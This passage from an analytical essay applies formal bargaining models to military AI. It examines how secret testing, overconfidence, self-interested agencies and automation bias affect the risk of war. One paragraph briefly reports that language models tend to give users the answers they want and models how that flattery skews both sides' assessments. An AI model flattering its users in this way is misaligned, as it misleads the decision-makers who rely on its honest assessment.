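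If there is no risk of war, a state loses nothing by exaggerating. A procedure that always kept the peace would therefore have to give a state the same deal, on average, whatever its evidence. Otherwise, the state would claim to have whatever evidence got it the best deal. That deal has to satisfy both A and B at their most confident.

In the two-test example, the difference is 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24, which exceeds the combined costs of 0.2, so peace can't be guaranteed. Both tests concern the same software, so their results are related, and this breaks one of Fey and Ramsay's assumptions. But working through the example directly gives the same cut-off of 0.75 for q. A third country could make up the 0.04 shortfall by adding that amount to the pie, for example as aid to both sides if they settle.

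If only the costs are uncertain, a division that matches the two sides' chances of winning still keeps the peace. But a state that is very willing to fight gets no more from this division than a reluctant one would. Fey and Ramsay show that a state more willing to fight can expect a better result only under a procedure that carries some risk of war, so it may not want to accept the peaceful division.

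The Arab-Israeli war of 1973 illustrates uncertainty about strength. After the war of 1967, Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would fight if they attacked, but they didn't know how well its army would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts.

AI seems likely to produce mostly this harder kind of uncertainty. The uses that are hardest to measure in peacetime, such as steering drones through jamming, breaking into enemy networks and planning campaigns, mainly affect who would win. Savings in lives, which mainly affect one side's costs, are somewhat easier to estimate. Many systems will affect both who would win and the costs, which may be worse. In a 2007 draft of the same paper, Fey and Ramsay also considered states that are uncertain about the value of war in general, and found that no procedure could rule out war.

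### When the rival knows more than the owner

In bargaining models, the owner of a weapon usually knows the most about it. With software, the enemy may know more. If B has broken into A's networks, copied the drone software and studied it for months, it may have found a flaw that A's testers missed, or inserted one itself.

Rendall and colleagues think that both sides could then expect to win. They consider miscalculation especially likely in a crisis, when leaders have very little time to deal with huge amounts of AI-generated data.

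A could run this risk knowingly. Suppose A has no evidence about whether its software works and thinks there is a 10% chance that B has studied the software and knows. If A demands just under 0.6, B will accept unless it knows that the software fails, which has a 5% chance. A gets about 0.58 on average from this demand, but could demand only 0.4 if it wanted to be sure of peace, so it accepts the 5% risk of war.

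B can't easily prevent this by revealing what it knows. War is worth 0.6 to B while the flaw exists. If B proves that the flaw exists, A may fix it. A's chance of winning would then rise from 0.3 to 0.7, and war would be worth only 0.2 to B. If B only hints at the flaw, A may think B is bluffing.

A should treat unexpected resistance as possible evidence about its own software, much as a bidder should worry about winning an auction too easily. Leaders may find this hard, since Fearon knew of no clear case of a leader doing it.

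B's knowledge can also go out of date. If A replaces the model in a routine update, the flaw may disappear without either side noticing. If B then went to war, it would be counting on a flaw that no longer existed. The Pentagon's plan to deploy new models within 30 days of their release could make stolen knowledge much less reliable, and a rival might underestimate this effect.

### War from doubt about what the other side knows

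States can also fight when they agree exactly on each side's chance of winning. Suppose neither A nor B has tested the drone software, so both put p at 0.5. A knows that B has no evidence, but B thinks there is an 80% chance that A has tested the software and knows whether it works. B makes a single offer, and A must accept it or fight.

If B knew that A had no test result, it would offer 0.4 and A would accept. But B thinks A probably has one, and if the result was bad, A would settle for 0.2. These are B's average payoffs, given what it believes:

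| B's offer to A | Who would accept it | B's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Only an A that knows its software fails | 0.48 |
| 0.4 | An A that knows its software fails, or knows nothing | 0.44 |
| 0.6 | Any A | 0.40 |

B offers 0.2. A knows nothing about its own strength and values war at 0.4, so it refuses. B's uncertainty about whether A knows its own strength, a form of higher-order uncertainty, causes the war (see the article "What the Enemy Knows").

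A can't solve the problem by announcing that it hasn't tested the software. If A had tested the software and seen it fail, it would make the same announcement to get 0.4 instead of 0.2.

B makes the low offer whenever it thinks the chance that A has tested is above two thirds. An adviser who assumed, as bargaining theorists usually do, that a state knows its own strength would put that chance at 100%. The assumption could therefore be dangerous in a government as well as misleading in a model. The chance that A has paid for a test depends partly on what A expects B to believe.

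Even knowing the same facts isn't enough, because each side may not realize that the other knows them too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes a class in which every student knows that the teacher will be late, but each may think that nobody else does. The students have mutual knowledge, which becomes common knowledge if one of them says it aloud to the class, because then everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

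Suppose B's spies have found out that A never tested its software, but A doesn't know they have. A bluffs and demands 0.7, which B would have accepted if it believed that A's software had passed a reliable test. B knows there was no test and won't give more than 0.6, so it fights. If A had known what B's spies had found, it would have asked for less.

### When both sides use similar models

In the example, the two tests make their mistakes independently, but real tests might not. Both militaries could build their simulations on the same publicly available model, train their systems on similar data, or draw the same wrong lesson from the war in Ukraine.

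A shared error about the balance of power makes disagreement rarer. Suppose that half of the time, shared data gives B's simulation the same result as A's exercise, while each is still right 80% of the time. The chance that each side gets a result that favours itself then falls from 16% to 8%. When both tests wrongly show the drones working, A is too optimistic and B is too pessimistic, so they can avoid war by agreeing on a deal that favours A more than the true balance justifies. B would have reason to regret that deal if it learned the truth.

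Peace still can't be guaranteed, because the remaining disagreements are as large as before. Agreement between the tests is also weaker evidence than it looks, because two simulations built on the same model may provide little more information than one.

The effect is the opposite if the shared error favours whoever is using the model. Language models tend to give users the answers they seem to want. Suppose both general staffs ask the same model to assess the drones, and in half of cases it favours whichever side is asking. In the other half, it gives each side an independent assessment that is right 80% of the time. Both sides now get flattering results in 58% of cases.

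If they know about this tendency, they can allow for it. A puts p at 0.54 after a good result and B puts it at 0.46, so both would still accept any deal between 0.44 and 0.56. If each instead assumes its result is right 80% of the time, their estimates go back to 0.62 and 0.38, and in more than half of all cases no deal is acceptable to both.

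## Does learning one's own strength make war more or less likely?

In the example with two secret tests, both sides had already run their tests. In practice, a state chooses whether to learn its own strength, and its rival has to guess whether it did. In a model of this choice by Gibilisco and colleagues, the option of learning in secret can cause wars that would not happen if the state could not learn its strength. But if the rival has already decided to make a low offer, a state that has learned its strength is less likely to fight than one that hasn't.

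### The moves and the payoffs

Suppose A owns the new drone software and can test it, and B makes the offer. The model has four steps:

1. Chance determines A's extra strength, s, which is equally likely to be anywhere between −δ/2 and δ/2. Neither side sees it.
2. A decides whether to pay a cost, k, to learn s exactly. B sees neither the decision nor the result.
3. B offers A a share of the pie, x.
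4. A accepts the offer or goes to war.

War is worth p − cA + s to A and 1 − p − cB − λs to B. The spread, δ, measures how uncertain both sides are at the start. As before, λ is the fraction of A's extra strength that raises its chance of winning rather than lowering its cost of war. The cost of learning, k, is measured as a share of what is in dispute, so a k of 0.01 means that learning costs A 1% of it.

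### Why a low offer makes a test worthwhile

Suppose A's chance of winning could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. War is then worth between 0.2 and 0.6 to A, and 0.4 on average. If B thinks A hasn't tested its software, B offers 0.4. If A in fact doesn't know its own strength, it accepts, and B keeps all that the two sides save by avoiding war.

But if the offer is 0.4, A has a lot to gain from a test. Half the time, A would learn that it is stronger than average and should fight. War would then be worth 0.5 to it on average, 0.1 more than the offer. So the test is worth half of 0.1, or 0.05.

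If B offered 0.5 instead, A would want to fight only in the strongest quarter of cases, where it would gain 0.05 on average, so the test would be worth 0.0125. The test would also be worth 0.0125 if B offered 0.3. Without the test, A would reject that offer and fight, so the test would help only in the quarter of cases where war was worth less than 0.3.

The harshest offer that a state ignorant of its own strength would accept is therefore also the one that gives it the strongest reason to learn. The state is indifferent between accepting that offer and fighting, so almost any new information will decide its choice. A more generous offer is probably worth accepting whatever the test would show, and a much harsher one is probably worth refusing.

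B would still offer 0.4 if it expected A to have run the test. If B raised the offer to 0.41, A would accept at another 2.5% of its possible levels of strength. In those cases B would keep the 0.2 that war destroys, an average gain of 0.005. But B would also give up an extra 0.01 in the half of cases where A would have accepted 0.4 anyway, an average loss of 0.005 that cancels the gain. A tests if k is below 0.05, and there is then a 50% chance of war. If k is above 0.05, A doesn't test and there is no war.

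The cancellation happens because δ, at 0.4, is exactly twice the combined costs of war. If δ is smaller, B offers more to a rival that has learned its strength than to one that hasn't, and if δ is larger, B offers less.

### When uncertainty is low compared with the costs of war

In one of the cases that Gibilisco and colleagues use, p is 0.5, war reduces each side's payoff by 3/16 (about 0.19), δ is 0.5 and λ is 1. War is worth between 0.06 and 0.56 to A. B would offer 0.3125 to an A that did not know its own strength and 0.4375 to an A that did. B offers an informed A more because the losses from war are large and a slightly better offer makes war much less likely.

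If k is below about 0.016, A always learns its own strength. B expects this and offers 0.4375. A then fights only if war is worth more than 0.4375 to it, which happens with a 25% chance.

If k is above 0.0625, the cost of learning exceeds the most A could gain from it. A therefore stays ignorant, B offers 0.3125, and A accepts, so there is no war. The outcome is the same as when both states share the same uncertainty and neither can reduce it.

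Between those values, B can't be sure whether A has learned its own strength. If B were certain that A hadn't learned, it would offer 0.3125, and A would then want to learn. If B were certain that A had learned, it would offer 0.4375, and learning would not be worth the cost. In the only stable outcome, A learns some of the time and B makes an offer between these two amounts. This can happen without A deciding at random, as long as its decision depends on details B can't see, such as how busy the test ranges are.

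These results follow from the model's formulas:

| Cost of learning, k | Chance that A learns | B's offer | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.016 | 100% | 0.44 | 25% |
| 0.04 | 87% | 0.36 | 35% |
| Just below 0.0625 | 80% | 0.31 | 40% |
| Above 0.0625 | 0% | 0.31 | 0% |

War becomes more likely in the middle rows even though A learns its strength less often. As k rises, A will test its strength only if it expects a worse offer, because a worse offer makes the test more useful. B's offer therefore falls towards 0.31, and an A that has learned its strength becomes twice as likely to refuse it, with the chance rising from 25% to 50%. The chance that A has learned its strength falls only from 100% to 80%, which is too little to offset the rise in refusals.

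A gains from being able to test its forces in secret, even though this brings a risk of war. With k at 0.01, A gets about 0.44 on average after paying for the test, compared with 0.31 if it had no way to learn its own strength. B's average falls from 0.69 to 0.45. A state in A's position would therefore want this ability, and B would rather A didn't have it.

### When uncertainty is high, and war by accident

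In another of their cases, each side loses 1/8 by going to war and δ is 2/3, while p and λ are the same as before. A's chance of winning could be anything from 0.17 to 0.83. B would offer 0.375 if A did not know its own strength, but only 0.29 if A did. A's possible strengths are so spread out that a slightly better offer would make A only a little more likely to accept, and B would lose little enough in a war to take the risk.

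| Cost of learning, k | Chance that A learns | B's offer | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.047 | 100% | 0.29 | 62.5% |
| Just above 0.047 | 98% | Almost always 0.29 | 63.3% |
| 0.065 | 98% | 0.29 or 0.375, about equally often | 56% |
| Just below 0.083 | 98% | Almost always 0.375 | 49% |
| Above 0.083 | 0% | 0.375 | 0% |

The chance of war still peaks at a moderate cost of learning, but the rise from 62.5% to 63.3% is too small to base any advice on. The much larger change is at the bottom of the table, where the risk of war disappears once the cost of learning is too high.

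The small rise comes from wars that start when A hasn't learned its own strength. When k is just above 0.047, there is a 2% chance of this. B can't tell whether A is informed, so it almost always offers 0.29, the amount it designed for an informed A. An uninformed A values war at 0.375 and refuses. Gibilisco and colleagues describe B as triggering the war "accidentally," because B would have offered 0.375 if it had known that A was uninformed, and A would have accepted.

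War could also start this way in the earlier example of doubt about what the other side knows, but that example simply assumed that B believed A had probably tested its software. Here B has good reason to believe it, because B knows that A could test in secret and would often want to.

Accidents matter more when war costs less and uncertainty is greater. Suppose war costs each side only 1/16 and δ is 7/8. When k, the cost of learning, is low, the chance of war is 86%. When k rises just above 0.009, A stays ignorant 31% of the time, B almost always offers A 0.125, and the chance of war rises to 90%. About a third of these wars are accidents.

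A gains much less from secret learning when uncertainty is high. In the main high-uncertainty case, with k at 0.04, A averages 0.382 after the cost of the test is deducted, compared with 0.375 without the option to learn. That option also raises the chance of war from zero to 62.5% and lowers B's average from 0.625 to 0.42. A would still test, because B can't see whether A has tested and will make the low offer either way.

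### When learning prevents a war

A state can also learn that it is weaker than it thought. In the high-uncertainty case, if B offers 0.29, A always fights when it doesn't know its own strength. If A has learned its strength, there is a 37.5% chance that war is worth less than 0.29 to it, in which case it accepts. For that fixed offer, learning its strength cuts the chance of war from 100% to 62.5%.

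When B makes the low offer, war is less likely if A has tested than if it hasn't. But B makes that offer only because it believes A has probably tested. If A had no way to test, B would offer 0.375 and there would be no war, so the lower risk after a test isn't a case for secret testing.

When uncertainty is low, learning never prevents a war in this way. B always offers enough for A to accept if A doesn't know its own strength, so A will fight only if it has learned that it is strong.

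### Does more uncertainty mean more war?

In the model, if all the uncertainty is about who would win (λ is 1), greater uncertainty never makes war less likely. When the cost of learning is low, the chance of war is 1 − (cA + cB)/δ, as long as δ is larger than the combined costs, cA + cB. With cA and cB at 1/8 each and k at 0.02, the chance of war rises from 37.5% when δ is 0.4 to 50% at 0.5 and 62.5% at 2/3.

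If the cost of learning, k, is higher, at 0.07, and the costs of war stay the same, there is no war until δ reaches 0.56, because below that a test isn't worth its cost. The chance of war then jumps to about 50%, and it is 54% when δ is 2/3.

More uncertainty could reduce the risk of war only by making A more likely to test when B is making low offers, since that is when a test can prevent a war. When λ is 1, more uncertainty makes A less likely to test in that situation. If A might be very weak, B expects to do well in a war against a weak A, so it cuts its offer sharply. As uncertainty grows, the offer soon becomes so low that A would refuse it in nearly every case, so a test is unlikely to change A's decision.

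The result can differ when A is unsure only about its own costs (λ is 0). B's prospects in a war no longer depend on what A would learn, so B cuts its offer only half as fast as δ grows, and a test becomes more valuable to A. Suppose p is 0.6, war costs A 0.1 on average and B 0.05, and k is 0.05. As δ rises past 0.9, A goes from learning 86% of the time to always learning, and the chance of war falls from 71% to 67%.

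This exception is of doubtful relevance to military AI. With δ at 0.9, A's cost of war could be anywhere from −0.35 to 0.55. A negative cost means that A would benefit from fighting, apart from anything it might win. That might be true of a government that expects a war to keep it in power. Gibilisco and colleagues note that American presidents privately tried to judge the domestic political costs before the wars against Iraq in 1991 and 2003. But unmanned vehicles can't reduce an army's losses below zero. When λ is 0, the exception always requires that A's cost of war might be negative, because δ must be more than twice the combined costs.

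Uncertainty about who would win isn't always more dangerous than uncertainty about losses, though. In the low-uncertainty case with cheap learning, the chance of war is 25% when A's strength comes from a better chance of winning (λ = 1) and 37.5% when it comes from lower losses (λ = 0). A strong A is a worse enemy for B when λ is 1, so B offers more to avoid fighting it. In the high-uncertainty case, the chance of war is instead higher when λ is 1 (62.5%) than when λ is 0 (56%). Fey and Ramsay find that uncertainty about strength is harder to deal with, but their result concerns whether any bargaining procedure could guarantee peace, while these figures are for one procedure, a single final offer.

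### What the model leaves out

In the model, only A can learn its own strength by testing its forces. If B could do the same, A would try to infer B's result from B's offer, as in the example with two tests, and B would choose its offer with that in mind. Gibilisco and colleagues leave this case for future work.

The model also assumes that A learns everything at once, whereas a real exercise gives a noisy answer. The model can still accommodate a noisy test, because the bargaining depends on how far the test could move A's estimate. Suppose A's chance of winning could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, but the best available test could only shift A's estimate to somewhere between 0.45 and 0.55. The model then applies with a δ of 0.1 instead of 0.4, and both sides remain equally uncertain about whatever the test can't settle. If war costs each side 0.1 and the test costs almost nothing, there is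 almost no risk of war, because B would rather make an offer that A would accept after nearly any test result.

Noisy news can have odd effects when it reaches the side making the demand. *Learning to Fight* (Fey 2015) examines a state that knows nothing about its chance of winning, which could be anything from 0 to 1, and faces a rival that knows that chance exactly. Before making a final demand, the state gets one piece of good or bad news, perhaps from a skirmish or a training exercise. A stronger state is more likely to get good news.

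Suppose war costs each side 0.1. Without any news, the state demands 0.9 of the pie and there is an 80% chance of war. After bad news it demands only 0.7, but the chance of war rises to 84%. The state is probably weaker than it thought, so its rival will insist on more, and the smaller demand doesn't fully make up for this. After good news the chance of war is 67%. Good and bad news are equally likely, so in this example information raises the risk of war half of the time but lowers it slightly on average, to 76%.

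The model's most important limit is probably that B's offer is final. In the low-uncertainty case, when A refuses 0.44, B learns that A is strong and would like to offer more, but the model doesn't let it. *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?* (Leventoğlu and Tarar 2008) found that if states can exchange offers and counteroffers, they can reach a peaceful agreement despite private information, as long as the dissatisfied state isn't too impatient. A strong state can show its strength by waiting, but a weak state also has a reason to hold out, and a state that fears a surprise attack may be unwilling to wait. The model's percentages are therefore best read as showing how the risk changes with the cost of learning, not how often real crises would end in war.

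The risk of war also depends on whether A decides to test before or after B makes its offer. If B went first, it could offer enough that A would choose not to test. In the low-uncertainty case with k at 0.04, A would accept an offer just above 0.36 without testing, which would eliminate the 35% risk of war. Gibilisco and colleagues think this order might suit a scheduled summit, where the two sides can't tell what they need to find out until they have seen the offers. In most crises, though, a state can run tests long before its rival makes a final offer.

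The model hasn't been tested against real crises, and testing it would be difficult. Researchers often treat a new leader in office as a sign of greater uncertainty and check whether war is more common under new leaders. If states respond to uncertainty by running secret tests, and their rivals respond by changing their offers, it would be hard to tell whether a weak correlation between uncertainty and war supports or undermines bargaining theory.

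### Arming in secret

States can also create a risk of war by building weapons in secret, as Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori argued in *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War*.

Jackson and Morelli (2007), in *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars*, explain the main step in the argument. Suppose that two states have each built a secret drone force, and that these forces are certain to keep the peace. Since neither state can see the other's force, either could scrap its own, save the money and still have peace. Both would therefore be tempted to disarm, so arming would not be a stable choice.

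But disarming isn't stable either. Suppose war destroys a fifth of what two states, A and B, are dividing, and a state with drones beats one without them 75% of the time. If B is unarmed, war is worth 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 to an armed A, compared with 0.5 from an even split. A would therefore build drones in secret if they cost less than the difference of 0.1. In the stable outcome, each state arms some of the time and hides whether it has, and sometimes two states fight because one or both guessed wrong about the other.

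This argument depends on secrecy, because a force can deter an attack only if the rival can see it. Jackson and Morelli also found that permanent peace is rarely possible when states can see each other's arms, but for a different reason. If two states had matching forces and never fought, either one could cut its forces slightly without being attacked, and the balance that kept the peace would start to break down.

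*Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) describes a version of its model that fits AI quite well. Each state invests in a technology that may or may not make it strong, rather than secretly choosing whether to arm. The rival can see how much the state spends, but only the state learns whether the technology worked. The results are the same as when states arm secretly. A government could therefore publish its whole military AI budget and still leave its rivals unsure whether the spending had made it stronger.

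They also found that direct peace talks can make war more common overall when arming is neither very cheap nor very expensive. Talks make any given dispute less likely to end in war, but this makes it safer to enter a dispute with a strong army, so more states arm. A mediator can avoid this problem by hearing from each side in private and passing on only part of what each says.

Secret arming and secret testing both give a state information that its rival lacks. Arming can only make the state stronger, but testing what it already has may show that it is weak. So a secret test can lead a state to accept a bad deal, which a secret weapon is unlikely to do.

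### Secret tests of AI

Gibilisco and colleagues don't discuss AI, so applying their model to it takes some guesswork. But governments are running AI tests and keeping the results secret. In May 2026, the American standards agency NIST announced agreements with AI developers that let its evaluation centre test their models in classified settings (NIST, 2026). Developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which gives testers a better idea of what a model could do. According to MeriTalk, the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, has a key role in a newer voluntary testing programme. The agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

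China can therefore be fairly sure that the United States is testing its best AI models, but it doesn't know most of the results. This resembles the case where learning is easy and B expects A to have learned. However, these evaluations mostly measure what a model can do, and it is hard to infer the chance of winning a war from any test score. China has much less reason to be sure whether the American military has tested a finished system in realistic conditions, especially after the cuts to the Pentagon's test office. In the formal model, that kind of doubt leads to accidental wars.

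The size of k for military AI is hard to estimate. In money, it is probably small compared with the stakes. If a disputed territory were worth $100 billion to A, learning would count as cheap in the low-uncertainty case at anything up to about $1.6 billion, enough to fund many exercises. But money may not be the main obstacle. A realistic trial of drones against jamming takes months, which a state in a crisis may not have, and the enemy may watch the trial by satellite. If A's military replaces its models every 30 days, it also has to keep paying for new tests, and B can't assume that A still knows how strong it is just because A tested its software last year.

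States can't learn some things in peacetime, such as how well an enemy's secret countermeasures work, but shared ignorance of this kind doesn't cause war in the model. The risk comes from tests that a rival can't see and from which a state learns a lot about how it would do in a war. A secret exercise with a whole brigade and a skilled opposing team might be such a test. A high score on a multiple-choice exam wouldn't create this risk, as long as both governments understood how little the score meant.

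Better evaluation methods could therefore increase the risk of war before they reduce it, by lowering k, A's cost of learning what its AI would add in a war. In the low-uncertainty case, reducing k from 0.07 to 0.06 would raise the chance of war from zero to about 40%, because A would start to test. Reducing k further, to 0.01, would lower the chance to 25%. In the high-uncertainty case, once A had started testing, further reductions in k would do little to reduce the risk, and over most of the remaining range they would increase it.

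A state might do better by letting its rival know that it has run a test. Gibilisco and colleagues suggest that it could publicise an exercise while keeping the results secret. In the low-uncertainty case, convincing B that A had run a test would raise B's offer from as little as 0.31 to 0.44. When uncertainty is high, an informed A gets a worse offer than an ignorant one, so A would rather have B think that A knew nothing. That would be very hard to prove, because a government can't show its rival the absence of a test.

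## What if a state is wrong about how much it knows?

In the models so far, states often know little about their own strength, but they are aware of how uncertain they are. A government with a poor test, for example, knows that the test is poor. Overprecision, which means treating an estimate as more accurate than it is, can cause wars that ignorance alone would not.

### Trusting a weak test too much

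In the example with two secret tests of A's drones, suppose each test is right 60% of the time, but each government thinks its own is right 80% of the time. After a good result, A should put its chance of winning at 0.54 and accept anything above 0.44. Instead it puts the chance at 0.62 and demands at least 0.52. B makes the same mistake after a result favourable to B and won't let A have more than 0.48.

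Both sides get flattering results at the same time in 24% of cases, and bargaining then always fails. Leaders who knew how weak the tests were would always reach a deal. If the tests really were right 80% of the time, bargaining would fail in only 16% of cases.

If only A makes the mistake, a narrow bargaining range remains, from 0.52 to 0.56. Bargaining fails only if the average of the two sides' assumed accuracies is more than 75%. So if B correctly assumes 60%, A would have to assume more than 90% for bargaining to fail.

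A could still learn something from B's refusal to settle. If A thought B's test was as good as its own, it would conclude that the results cancel out. But a government that overrates its own test may not rate its rival's as highly. Suppose each side thinks its own test is right 90% of the time and the other's 60%. Even if they shared their results, A would put its chance of winning at 0.64 and B would put A's chance at 0.36, so they still couldn't agree.

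Ignorance makes this error possible. If both sides knew that A's chance of winning was between 0.45 and 0.55, their estimates could differ by at most 0.1, less than the combined costs of war, however overconfident they were. When anything from 0.3 to 0.7 is plausible, their estimates could differ by as much as 0.4. A state that has never used its drones in a war also has no record to check its confidence against.

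### How sure officials are

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected more than 60,000 probability estimates from 1,894 military and civilian officials of over forty NATO members and partner countries. Most were attending colleges that prepare officers for senior rank. They estimated the chances that statements about world affairs were true, such as "NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined."

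When these officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. About two thirds of them would have scored better by answering 50% to every question. They did have some knowledge, since the statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit.

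That gap is larger than the one in the drone example. If A and B treated tests that were right 57% of the time as right 90% of the time, A would insist on at least 0.56 and B would offer no more than 0.44 whenever each state's test result favored it. This would happen in about 25% of cases.

Officials also leaned towards believing whatever claim was in the question. Friedman asked some of them how likely it was that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and asked others the reverse. Across 280 such questions, the average answers to the two versions added up to 110% instead of 100%. If A's staff asked whether the drones would work and B's staff asked whether its jammers would stop them, each might put the chance at 55%. That bias is too small to prevent a deal by itself, since any deal between 0.42 and 0.58 would still suit both.

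These were quick survey answers, and a government normally puts far more work into deciding on war. Studies of real intelligence forecasts have had mixed results, and one that Friedman cites found that Canadian analysts of the Middle East were not confident enough. The survey figures are therefore probably too pessimistic about careful assessments. But leaders don't always ask for a careful assessment. Friedman's example is the Bush administration, which put little systematic effort into assessing the long-term risks of invading Iraq and assumed that stabilising the country would be easy.

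Brief training reduced officials' errors. Before answering, a randomly chosen group spent about two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier participants. Their average error score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for officials who hadn't read this. Answering 50% to everything would have scored 0.25, so even the trained group was too sure of itself.

### How a leader ends up misinformed

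Leaders rely on agencies to test drones, and those agencies may have different goals from the leaders. Davis (2021), in *War as an Internal Information Problem*, models a leader who knows everything about the enemy but depends on an intelligence agency to learn how strong the leader's own side is.

Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.7, 0.3 or 0, each equally likely, and each side loses 0.1 by going to war. The agency learns A's true chance and reports to A's leader, who then makes a demand. B either accepts it or fights. B knows A's true strength, so it would accept a demand of up to 0.8, 0.4 or 0.1, respectively. If the agency reported honestly, the leader would demand exactly that much and there would be no war.

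Now suppose the agency values victory twice as highly as the leader does. When A's chance of winning is 0.3, war is worth 2 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.5 to the agency, more than the 0.4 a deal would bring. So the agency reports 0.7, hoping the leader will ask for too much. When A has no chance, the agency reports this honestly, because it doesn't want a war that A is sure to lose.

The leader understands all this and takes a report of 0.7 to mean that the chance of winning is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.3. Asking for 0.4 would avoid war. Asking for 0.8 would bring 0.8 half of the time and a war worth 0.2 the other half, an average of 0.5. Since 0.5 is more than 0.4, the leader asks for 0.8, and overall there is a war in a third of cases.

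Davis's leader is ignorant but not overprecise, because the leader discounts the report by the right amount. Believing the report would be worse. Suppose, for example, that the leader's true chance of winning is four times as likely to be 0.3 as 0.7. A leader who discounts the report would now ask for 0.4 and keep the peace, while one who believed it would ask for 0.8, and B would fight 80% of the time.

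Davis calls the paper "extremely preliminary" and concedes that B would rarely know more about A's strength than A's own leader does. He assumes it does in order to show that uncertainty about one's own side can be enough to cause war. The assumption is also less far-fetched for software, which an enemy may have stolen and studied. A more serious limit is that the agency in the model knows the truth. With a new AI system, the agency may know no more than the leader.

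Companies that sell military AI have their own reasons to exaggerate. Erskine and Miller (2026) collect some of their promises in *Computer says, "war"*. Palantir said that adding Anthropic's Claude to its software would "dramatically improve intelligence analyses." Anduril, announcing a partnership with OpenAI, wrote of "faster, more accurate decisions in high-pressure situations." These claims may prove true, but they are about how well people will decide in a crisis, which is among the hardest things to measure in peacetime.

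A vendor may also be less honest than Davis's agency about a hopeless system. The agency fears losing a war, but the vendor gets paid when the government buys the software, and most systems are never used in a major war. If a vendor would praise its product however well it worked, its praise should not change anyone's estimate. The armed services' incentives are mixed, because a service whose budget depends on a drone programme will want good results from it, while one whose pilots might lose their jobs to drones may want bad results.

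A leader can get the wrong impression even if nobody lies. Suppose a contractor runs three independent trials, each right 60% of the time, and tells the ministry about a success if there was one. The ministry will hear of a success 94% of the time if the software works and 78% of the time if it doesn't. A ministry that started at even odds should therefore raise its belief that the software works only to 54%. A minister who thinks there was a single trial will raise it to 60%, and one who also overestimates the trial's accuracy will raise it further. An independent test office can ask how many trials there were, which is one reason the cuts to American testing matter.

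Erskine and Miller also worry that leaders may mistake a language model's convincing imitation of reasoned judgement for real judgement and defer to it. A leader could then be too confident in an assessment of the state's AI because an AI system helped write it.

### What Russia got wrong in 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine is a recent case of misplaced confidence, although AI had little to do with it. According to CIA director William Burns, Vladimir Putin thought his modernised army could win quickly. Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, working with a Ukrainian general, reported in November 2022 that Russia had planned to complete the invasion in ten days and annex the country by that August. Russia instead abandoned its attack on Kyiv after about five weeks.

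Many of Moscow's misjudgments were about Ukraine. It expected the government to flee or collapse and most of the population to accept occupation. It also seems to have expected a weaker response from Europe and the United States than they gave.

The Russian government misjudged its own forces as well. The military analysts Michael Kofman and Rob Lee wrote in 2022 that Russia kept its units at only 70% to 90% of full strength in peacetime, which left many of them short of infantry. Trucks broke down, secure radios were scarce, and the air force failed to destroy Ukraine's air defences.

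Russia's mistakes about Ukraine and its mistakes about its own army are hard to separate by looking at the results. Because Moscow expected little resistance, it sent long columns down main roads and told many of its officers about the invasion only at the last minute. A much better army might also have failed with that plan. The shortage of soldiers is the clearest example of Russia misjudging itself, since the general staff could count its own troops. It is unclear whether Putin knew the figures or understood what they meant for a long war.

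Frightened advisers were probably part of the problem. In March 2022 the White House said that Putin's advisers were too afraid to tell him the truth about how the war was going. A frightened adviser would hide that the army was hopeless, whereas the agency in Davis's model wants a war but would report this honestly. But fear can't explain everything, because many American officials also expected Russia to win quickly, and they had no reason to flatter Putin. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours.

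If a government can overrate battalions it can inspect and count, it could easily overrate its software. The comparison is limited, though, because Putin's confidence came partly from earlier successes in Crimea and Syria, and a state with an untried AI system would have no such victories to mislead it.

### Overconfidence in a wargame

Dominic Johnson and colleagues (2006), in *Overconfidence in Wargames*, tested whether people who overrate themselves are more likely to attack. Two hundred volunteers played leaders of imaginary countries in a dispute over newly discovered diamonds. They could spend money on their armies, negotiate or fight. Before starting, each predicted their rank among the 200 players. Accurate predictions would have averaged 100.5, but the average predicted rank was significantly better than that. The players who expected to do best were more likely to launch unprovoked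 attacks.

The players overrated their own ability, whereas overprecision means overrating the accuracy of a piece of evidence. Both errors would affect bargaining in the same way, since both sides would expect too much. The players also resembled a state with a new weapon in that they were predicting how well they would do at something they hadn't tried. But unlike national leaders, they had no advisers, and no lives depended on their predictions. Leaders have also survived long political careers, which could have made them either more careful or more sure of themselves.

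*Fortune Favours the Bold*, which uses a computer simulation of competing states, offers a reason why such a costly bias might persist. If states attack only when they have an overwhelming advantage, an unbiased state will pass up many wars it would probably have won, and a bolder rival will gain from fighting those wars.

### Cadets and automation bias

People can also trust a particular AI system's output too much, a tendency known as automation bias. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Each person had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then gave them advice, which was sometimes wrong, and they could change their answer.

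In the easier rounds, where people could check the picture themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Kahn and colleagues estimated rates of about 8% and 18% when they looked only at trials where the AI was wrong and adjusted for differences such as skill at the task. But the cadets were no better at accepting good advice. Both groups stuck with a wrong answer despite correct advice from the AI in about 45% of trials.

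The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested. That is sensible if the description is accurate. But a ministry that describes a system as thoroughly tested when it isn't may mislead well-trained officers the most.

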